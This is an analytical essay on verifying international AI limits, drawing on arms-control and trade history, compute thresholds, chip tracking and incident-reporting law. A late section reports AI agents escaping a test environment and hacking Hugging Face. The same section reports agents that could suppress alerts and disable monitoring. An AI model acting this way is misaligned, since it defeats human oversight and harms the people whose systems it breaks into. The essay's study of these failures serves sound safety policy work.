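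A comprehensive ban came in 1996, 33 years after the "first step", but it has not entered into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear facilities, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* reported in October 2025 that nine ratifications were still missing. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

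Even so, testing has almost stopped. Since 1998 only North Korea has held confirmed nuclear tests, six in all, the last in 2017. Russia and the United States announced their own halts in 1991 and 1992, before the negotiations began, because the Cold War was over. Both countries therefore ended the hidden practice before the treaty was written, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

### The scientists who started early

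The comprehensive ban could draw on a monitoring system because a group of scientists had been working on one for 20 years. In 1973 two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left a meeting of seismologists in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything usable. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976. Console, a former member, tells its history in *The GSE Story* (2025).

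The group included scientists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Its task was the technical one of specifying a network of seismic stations, a way to send their data and centres to analyse it, and it did not have to decide whether there should be a treaty. Its members practised on data from natural earthquakes, which no government minded sharing. They ran a first global test in 1984 and a second in 1991, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the ban.

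Under the group's system, each station routinely sent a brief summary of every signal it detected, including its time and strength, and sent the full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. An AI agreement on data centres could work the same way, with short routine reports on chip use and detailed logs only for suspicious periods.

Ringdal (1996), a Norwegian seismologist and the group's first scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four methods planned for the treaty, largely because of this work. The system has since performed well even though the treaty is not in force. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the network was still operating provisionally, with 41 of 50 main seismic stations and 96 of 120 auxiliary ones contributing. It placed the explosion within an area of 109 square kilometres, about a ninth of the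 largest area inspectors could search under the treaty. But the seismic data could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, and air samples were ambiguous. On-site inspection could help answer that question, but it is the part of the system that cannot be used until the treaty enters into force.

It is hard to say how much credit the group deserves for the ban. It worked for years with no prospect of a treaty, and the end of the Cold War did more to bring one about than the group's seismic work. But once talks opened in January 1994, they took less than three years, and the negotiators had a tested design for the hardest part of the verification. Daley wants an AI version of the group, but warns that it could not take two decades and would have to work in short cycles that participants can revise. The original group also reported to an established disarmament conference, and AI has no equivalent.

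### Launchers, then warheads

The missile treaties are the most encouraging case, because later agreements covered what the first one left out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't show.

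Both sides then added warheads to their missiles. The American Minuteman III carried three, each with its own target, and the largest Soviet missile of the next generation carried up to ten. Like the move to underground testing, this shift began before the agreement, when the United States started deploying such missiles in 1970. The freeze gave both sides another reason to continue, because adding warheads was the remaining way to increase the firepower of a fixed number of launchers.

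Negotiators found a partial remedy in the SALT II treaty of 1979. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, whatever it carried. Flight tests were visible from outside, so the rule used them to limit warheads that were hidden from view. The US Department of Defense notes that SALT II never entered into force, although both sides complied with it until 1986. The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced inspections, and the START treaty of 1991 combined them with limits on warheads. According to Perkovich, the two stockpiles fell overall from roughly 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to about 4,000 strategic warheads each.

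Fifteen years passed between the launcher freeze and the first inspections, which makes it hard to cite this history as proof that limits on visible activities lead to limits on hidden ones. Satellites improved in that time, and negotiators got to know each other's weapons and habits. But the Soviet Union accepted inspectors only after Gorbachev came to power, and a different leader might have kept them out. The early treaties probably made the later ones easier to write without making them likely.

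*The Purposes of Arms Control*, a history of the ideas behind such agreements, suggests another reason why a first step may not lead to a second. It finds that successful agreements have brought together supporters with different aims. Advocates of disarmament accept partial limits as part of a longer programme. People who want a stable balance tend to be sceptical of partial limits and prefer to settle a military problem permanently. Others support a deal because it hurts the rival more than their own side. Such a coalition can agree on a launcher freeze and then disagree about what to do next.

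The later steps also proved reversible. The INF Treaty and the earlier treaty on missile defences have both collapsed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the last remaining treaty on the two countries' long-range weapons. That ended cooperative verification three years before the treaty's limits expired in February 2026. Both sides still have satellites, so each can see roughly what it could in 1972.

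### Biological weapons: a ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

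The Soviet Union also broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it. This time American satellites spotted the construction, in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and corrected it. The comparison favours visible limits, but visibility may not be the only reason the outcomes differed. A single radar is easier to give up than an entire weapons programme, and the correction came late in the 1980s, when Soviet policy was changing anyway.

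The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification later and failed. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. So starting with the hidden practice did not lead to a complete agreement either. Most countries accept the rule in principle, but more than 50 years later there is still no permanent system for checking who follows it.

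### Tariffs and the barriers behind them

Trade negotiators also began with the visible barriers. A tariff is a published tax that any importer can look up. Product standards, subsidies and licensing rules can also keep foreign goods out, but they often have legitimate purposes, so it is hard to tell when they are disguised protection. For the first decades after the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, governments mostly cut tariffs. In 1979 they agreed on the first broad set of codes on other barriers, which bound only the countries that signed them. Rules that bound every member came with the World Trade Organization in 1995.

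Economists and political scientists have used data to test whether governments replaced tariffs with less visible barriers. In *Optimal Obfuscation* (2006), Daniel Kono compared 75 countries in the 1990s. He expected elected politicians to cut the barriers that voters notice and keep the ones they don't. Democracies had lower tariffs than other countries but higher levels of less visible barriers, such as quotas. The difference was larger still for product standards and similar rules, which are the hardest to recognize as trade barriers. The study is about what voters can see, not what treaty partners can see, and rich democracies may have strict standards because their citizens want safe food. It supports the idea that politicians respond to visibility, but it doesn't show that trade agreements caused the shift.

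Nuno Limão and Patricia Tovar came closer to answering that question in *Policy Choice* (2011). They modeled a government under pressure from industries that want protection, then tested the model on detailed data from Turkey, which had promised to cut tariffs both in world trade talks and in its customs union with the European Union. They found displacement within this one country: where the promises restricted tariffs, other barriers became more likely and more restrictive. The new barriers did not fully offset the tariff cuts, so the agreements still made trade freer on balance.

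A substitute for a restricted practice usually costs more or works less well than the original. Underground tests were more expensive than atmospheric ones, and Turkish industries got back only part of the protection they had lost. How much a limit achieves therefore depends on how good the substitute is, but critics of partial limits in the AI debate often write as though displacement were total.

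### What carries over to AI

The cases give the proposal some support. Three governments agreed on a partial test ban in ten days after failing for five years to agree on a comprehensive one. Governments may similarly be able to agree on a limit on large data centres or training runs, even while none would let foreign inspectors read its laboratories' logs. Early technical work was also useful, even when the politics were hopeless, so governments could set up an expert group on AI verification before they agree on any limit.

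Earlier treaties give much less support to the idea that later steps follow. The test-ban parties promised in writing to keep negotiating, and the detection methods they had lacked arrived within a decade, yet the comprehensive ban took 33 years and still isn't in force. Verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit took 16 years, and the first missile inspections took 15. In the testing and missile cases, a change in political relations accounted for much of the later progress. Negotiators who want a second step would have to plan for it specifically, for instance with a clause that ties it to the first.

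Those intervals are also the worst part of the analogy, because the shortest was 15 years and Amodei's fear about AI agents concerned the coming months. Even if AI verification developed five times as fast as arms control did, rules on internal deployment would come three years after the first limit.

Displaced AI work may also be harder to detect than displaced nuclear tests. When the parties moved their tests underground, the explosions still produced tremors, and by the late 1960s other countries could usually identify them. AI work that moves into fine-tuning or unreleased models produces no comparable signal. Daley adds that some of the nuclear treaties depended on rivals accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A government that expects winning the AI race to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept any limit.

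A partial limit can be worth having even if nothing follows. Burr and Montford report that scientists at the National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from nuclear tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. The 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had done almost all of it up to then, and that benefit did not depend on a second treaty. Critics who say the treaty reduced pressure for a comprehensive ban may be right, but in July 1963 Khrushchev had just ruled out inspections and the Senate was unlikely to approve a comprehensive ban anyway, so the realistic alternative was no treaty.

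The reply works for nuclear testing because the visible activity was itself causing the harm. That is less certain for AI. A cap on training compute would be useful in itself if very large runs are what produce dangerous models, or if the cap slowed development enough to give governments time to respond. If most of the danger comes from what companies do internally with models they already have, the cap would leave most of it in place. Negotiators should therefore judge a first step by what it would achieve if no others followed. A limit on training runs is easier to defend by that standard than a bare count of data centres.

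## Chips, data centres and compute thresholds

Most plans for limiting AI start with compute because it is physical and a large training run can last long enough for someone to notice before it ends. Very few companies make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

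These advantages shrink with time. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that have already shipped. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere will grow unless governments intervene, and a party that cheats needs only enough untracked chips for one run. A register of chips is therefore worth starting early, even if the parties haven't decided what to limit.

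### How long a run takes

Four quantities determine the size of a training run:

compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and take about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 would take about 29 days. The smaller cluster would draw roughly 10 megawatts and the larger one roughly 100, so each would use about 69 gigawatt-hours over the full run.

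The table repeats the calculation for other limits that appear in laws and proposals.

| Size of run | 10,000 H100s (10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (100 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois) | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (European Union) | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban in a draft treaty) | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^22 FLOP (prior approval in the same draft) | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |

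A large cluster can reach a low compute limit before others notice the training run, so the argument that they will notice in time holds only for high limits and small clusters. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours, but a site with 100,000 H100s could break the draft's ban in seven hours. A low limit therefore has to rely on advance notice or on inspectors who are already at the site.

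### What a satellite or an electricity record shows

A data centre with 10,000 H100s looks unusual from above because it fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much bigger buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

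Joshua Clymer's image classifier, the main test of this so far, recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test also assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government disguises its sites, observers can't fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

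Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night, and some of them use as much as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to get the records, so this method suits a domestic regulator better than a rival state.

Outside observers can estimate the most computation a site could have done. Even running perfectly, 10,000 H100s would need 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, or about 58 days in a less precise number format that lets the chips run twice as fast. If satellite pictures show that a 10-megawatt site opened a month ago, it hasn't finished such a run. This only works if the observer knows roughly which chips are inside, because newer ones do more work per watt. After a year, the site could have done enough computation that the estimate no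 longer rules out a run of this size, and neither the pictures nor the power bill can show what the chips were computing.

Sales records cover some of what the pictures don't show. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It could place only 15% of the chips in a particular facility, though it looked only for large sites. After further tracing, perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner, and 1% of those would be enough for the 289-day run.

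The named owner of a chip isn't always its real user. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If the allegations are true, the sales records would show an ordinary purchase by a company in Singapore.

### What to count and what to require

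The drafters of an agreement can count facilities, chips or training runs. Facilities are the easiest to see, but developers can avoid a limit on large ones by building many small ones. Chips are a better unit because a chip keeps its serial number when its owner moves it. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because better methods of distributed training will let developers train one model across many sites. Counting training runs comes closest to measuring what people worry about, but it requires knowing what the chips compute.

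*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Even an efficient training run on 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster rule makes the training limit impractical to break outside monitored facilities.

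The parties must also decide what happens when a training run crosses the compute threshold. They can require notice of the run, monitoring while it happens, or a halt. Notice is the least demanding and probably the right place to begin, since a cap without it would leave other governments to infer violations from indirect evidence such as cooling towers.

MIRI admits that nobody knows what size of training run produces a dangerous model, and sets the threshold for its proposed ban slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Four of the treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set a ceiling on training compute, and these ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Two of them also cap processing speed, *A Narrow Path* at 10^19 operations a second and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^20. The speed cap is a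 clever addition because it sets a minimum warning time. A run needs more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 10^19 operations a second, and 116 days at 10^20.

Compute thresholds need to define "operation", because chips do low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision arithmetic. MIRI's draft counts operations both raw and converted to a standard precision, and uses the higher total.

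The last drafting problem is how to add up the compute of a training run that a developer has split. California's law counts a model's original training and all its later training together, which covers runs split over time. To cover runs split across locations, MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast enough connection or work together on a job. It also forbids owners to rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

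These rules are easier to write than to check. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could finish a 10^26 run in the same 289 days if splitting the run did not reduce efficiency, and each site's cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's from above. Cloud companies' records are not enough to check compliance, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, because each company has records only of its own customers and none has records of the machines that developers run themselves.

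### The thresholds in law and in MIRI's draft

EU law sets two compute thresholds for AI models. A model with a wide range of uses counts as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP and as a potential systemic risk from 10^25, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

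Three American states use a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and applies from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois also adopted the threshold in July 2026, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits.

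| Rule | Line | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation and compliance with copyright law |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A public report with each new model; for developers with over $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework |
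| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as California, plus a statement of ownership that large developers file with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| MIRI draft (not adopted) | 16 H100s | The owner must keep the cluster in a declared, monitored facility |
| MIRI draft (not adopted) | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, access to code and data, and approval on site |
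| MIRI draft (not adopted) | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| MIRI draft (not adopted) | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training |

None of the laws limits the size of a training run. A developer that crosses a compute threshold has to write and publish more, but can continue training. The laws also rely heavily on developers' own compute calculations. Ansari reviewed European, American and British policy and found no independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was accurate or whether a company had left out a run.

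MIRI's draft is much stricter. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP can start, inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present and approve it in writing, and either can refuse. The draft bans runs at a hundredth of the size at which California requires a developer to publish a report. By MIRI's count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. These rules would be an odd first step, but MIRI intends to build up to them in stages.

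MIRI suggests an alternative timetable for the chip rules that moves from the most observable sites to the least. States could declare and consolidate sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later, as intelligence agencies get better at finding them. MIRI acknowledges that this would give states that plan to cheat more time to hide their smaller sites.

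### Checking what the chips do

Four measures let an observer learn progressively more about the chips, from where they are to what they compute. Ansari rates the maturity of each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no new research), in need of research, or speculative.

The first step is a chip registry, which identifies each chip and tracks it from the factory to its destruction. MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to list every large cluster with its location and serial numbers. They must then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Ansari rates registries as near-term. The weak point is chips bought before the registry existed, because a list that omits 10,000 of them looks the same on paper as a complete one.

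Site inspections, which Ansari considers deployable now, can confirm that 50,000 chips are where their owner declared them, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. Rivals would most like to see military sites, but Barnett warns that governments may refuse to open them.

The next measure is usage logs. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network traffic and power for billing, so this measure can also be used now where the companies cooperate. According to Ansari, software can use such data to tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, if the software misclassified both kinds of work at the same rate, a site with 1,000 innocent jobs would produce about 50 false alarms. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, suggests giving inspectors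 temporary access to sample jobs to learn what a site's innocent work looks like.

Inspectors can also rerun part of the logged work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. How well this works depends heavily on the threshold. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 8% of a year's work. If the owner logs it under false descriptions and inspectors rerun 50 randomly chosen slices of equal size, they have about a 98% chance of hitting at least one false slice. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.08% of the year's work, and inspectors would need almost 3,800 slices for a 95% chance. MIRI's low ceiling is therefore much harder to police by sampling than California's threshold would be, even with identical access. Inspectors also can't detect a run by sampling the log if the owner leaves the chips out of it.

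The fourth measure is attestation, in which the hardware sends a signed statement about where it is or what it has done. Location is easier to attest than activity. A server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check locations for less than $1 million over several years. But a cheat who extracts the chip's secret key can make another device reply in its place.

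Verifying what chips are computing is much harder. The H100 has a protected area that can be used to verify the code running on a single chip, but not yet across the hundreds or thousands of chips that train a frontier model together. It also has counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably alter them. Ansari classes tamper-resistant meters as still at the research stage, with years of development and hardware replacement ahead. The measures that governments could use immediately mostly show where chips are and how busy they are, while those that would show compliance with a compute cap are the least ready.

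Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and a slow one to the outside, which would be enough to send text to customers but too slow to share the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so the host would reveal few secrets. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes. Ansari is more doubtful, calling restrictions inside the chip speculative and noting that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, so limiting connections could still be useful, though perhaps not for long.

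If none of this satisfies the other side, the owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. This is reliable but very expensive, because the owner can't use the chips to serve customers either.

### Why a threshold ages

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to train an equally capable model. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. Suppose governments want to stop a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At the slow rate, 1,100 H100s could train it in 289 days two years from now, and a site of that size wouldn't need the cooling towers that would reveal it. At the fast rate, about 170 H100s could do it one year from now. The compute needed would fall below MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years at the slow rate and in less than 14 months at the fast one.

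"Reasoning" models give better answers if they run for longer, but a training threshold doesn't count the compute used to run them. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of this compute might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. As developers get better at splitting training runs across small sites, governments could monitor smaller clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Monitoring smaller clusters would require many more inspections, and a competent state might get around the traffic checks. Developers can also transfer abilities from a larger model or retrain an old one, which takes far less compute than training a new model from scratch.

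*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that as compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation holds until about month 19. It lasts until month 25 or 26 if both countries carry out matched safety research that each can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost month 32. These dates depend on one set of assumptions, but they suggest that a cap on training should come with some control over new chips, and that cheaper monitoring helps cooperation last longer.

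Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft, thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months. The draft includes such restrictions and proposes to check them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This makes it harder to start with observable practices, because a compute cap may need an accompanying rule on what researchers think about and try out to stay effective, and that is about as hard to observe as anything in AI. The research rule could wait a few years if efficiency improves threefold a year, but not if it improves sixtyfold.

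A compute threshold can be useful even if it measures danger inaccurately, because it can pick out a few models for closer examination, including tests of how dangerous they are. Flagging the wrong model does little harm if crossing the threshold only means more paperwork. Mondaq reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Examining 30 models closely is realistic, but a threshold that 200 models exceed would no longer single out the frontier.

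Governments can also revise the threshold. The European Commission can update its own, although the law sets no automatic formula. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, and one of its criteria is whether outsiders can verify who is covered. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can respond to an emergency by immediately changing a limit for thirty days.

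Agreeing on whether to raise or lower a threshold may be harder. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the European threshold outdated and wanted it raised. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, because those keep getting bigger, but if it is meant to mark the point where a model becomes dangerous, it should come down as training becomes more efficient. If a law doesn't specify which purpose the threshold serves, the threshold will probably drift upwards, since companies have a strong interest in raising it. In MIRI's draft, an emergency cut to the threshold lapses after thirty days if either the United States or China objects.

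The reply is convincing for notice and disclosure, but weaker for a cap. An outdated cap permits what it was meant to prevent, and efficiency could improve sixtyfold before a yearly review. A chip register stays useful for longer. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones both keep working as the threshold falls, though they cost more, while the search for hidden sites breaks down. Governments that expect to lower the threshold later should register chips now, while the sites that matter are still large enough to be spotted by their cooling towers.

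## Disclosure and incident reporting

Under current laws, crossing a compute threshold mostly obliges a developer to write documents, so the laws are only as useful as those documents. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but very few people can tell whether the report is true, and it is harder still to tell whether the company left something out.

### What outsiders can check in a report

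California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Anyone can check whether and when the report was published, so a developer can't skip it unnoticed. The statements within a report can differ greatly in how well outsiders can test them.

Outsiders can also test some of the report's contents. The text the California Legislature adopted requires the report to list the languages the model supports. If the developer lists Korean, a researcher with an account can try the model in Korean.

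Outsiders have to trust the developer on other statements. For example, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but an outsider cannot check a company's statement that it looked for dangerous behaviour in an unreleased version of a model and found none.

Developers can make more of their statements testable by publishing the code and prompts behind a safety test, so that others can repeat it on the released model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information and found that many gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high test score may be partly due to the model having seen the questions before.

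Omissions are the biggest problem in incident reporting. A victim may contradict a company that misdescribes an incident, but if the company reports nothing, a regulator can't tell whether it had no incidents or concealed one unless a victim, an employee or a journalist speaks up.

### What the law requires

California already requires incident reports, and New York will from January. New York borrowed much of California's wording but set a much shorter deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

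| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, and still file the 72-hour report |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
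| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Anonymised summary for lawmakers | Yearly from January 2027 | From January 2028 |

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an internal investigation open.

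Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An event that hurts nobody can count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring and the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent could therefore escape and hack another company without its developer having to report it.

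Every large developer takes in more than $500 million a year, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. If a developer thought it had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding one incident would be at most $200,000. The European Union's maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, is at least 15 times as high for the same company. Smaller frontier developers in California must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

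SB 53 offers some protection against false statements that outsiders can't test. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who tell the state's attorney general about violations or serious dangers. The ban on retaliation covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team has to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

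In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their legal duties, which include reporting serious incidents involving the largest models. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the transparency index, mainly because they published more about how people use their models and what uses they allow. They may have been more open before they signed.

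China's Cyberspace Administration has recently required safety tests, controls on model behaviour and ways of tracing models, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026). The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. An incident-reporting bill and the FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress, and the White House Accord sets no reporting duty. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but doing so is voluntary, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

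### More than 80 losses of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself announced the incident. In November, California sued the company, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

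IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of such cases, not a count of separate cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The state is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Many of the cases may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident if they injured nobody and did limited damage.

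Even with this figure, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is less safe than its competitors or just counts more carefully. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI lacks transparency. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. A standard way of counting such cases would help settle this disagreement.

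The case may also discourage companies from disclosing problems. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A competitor that found the same problem and kept quiet would have given the state less evidence to use against it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

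### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no items and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

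The table gives the average score for each commitment. The last column is a judgement about whether outsiders could see that a company had broken the commitment, and is not part of the study.

| Commitment | Average score | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% (84% among the eight companies that make such models) | Mostly |
| Public reports on models | 64% | Yes |
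| Research on risks to society | 55% | Partly |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% | Hardly |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% | Hardly |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Partly |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Yes |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Hardly |

The three commitments that outsiders can see best average about 61%, using the 84% figure for marking, and the three they can hardly see average 37%. This seems to support the idea that companies keep visible promises better, but the scoring method would produce a gap like this even if companies kept all their promises equally well. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed compliance, so it lost points for anything it did in private. It may have good reasons to keep its security measures private, since publishing them can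 help thieves. (The study's abstract gives 17% for weight security instead of 23%. The difference is that the abstract counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as scoring zero, while the table of scores gives it 100%.)

Comparing equally visible promises is more informative. A reward scheme has to be public to attract anyone, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment. Under a single commitment on public reporting, all 16 companies published what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect record on capabilities to market forces. Visibility alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and companies may keep a visible promise mainly when it also helps them sell the product.

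The transparency index shows the same pattern. Companies earned 49% of the available points on how people use their models and 46% on the models themselves, but only 27% on what went into building them. Nine of the 13 companies named their computing provider, but training compute, which legal thresholds depend on, was among the topics they disclosed least. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the 2024 edition but gave no figure in 2025.

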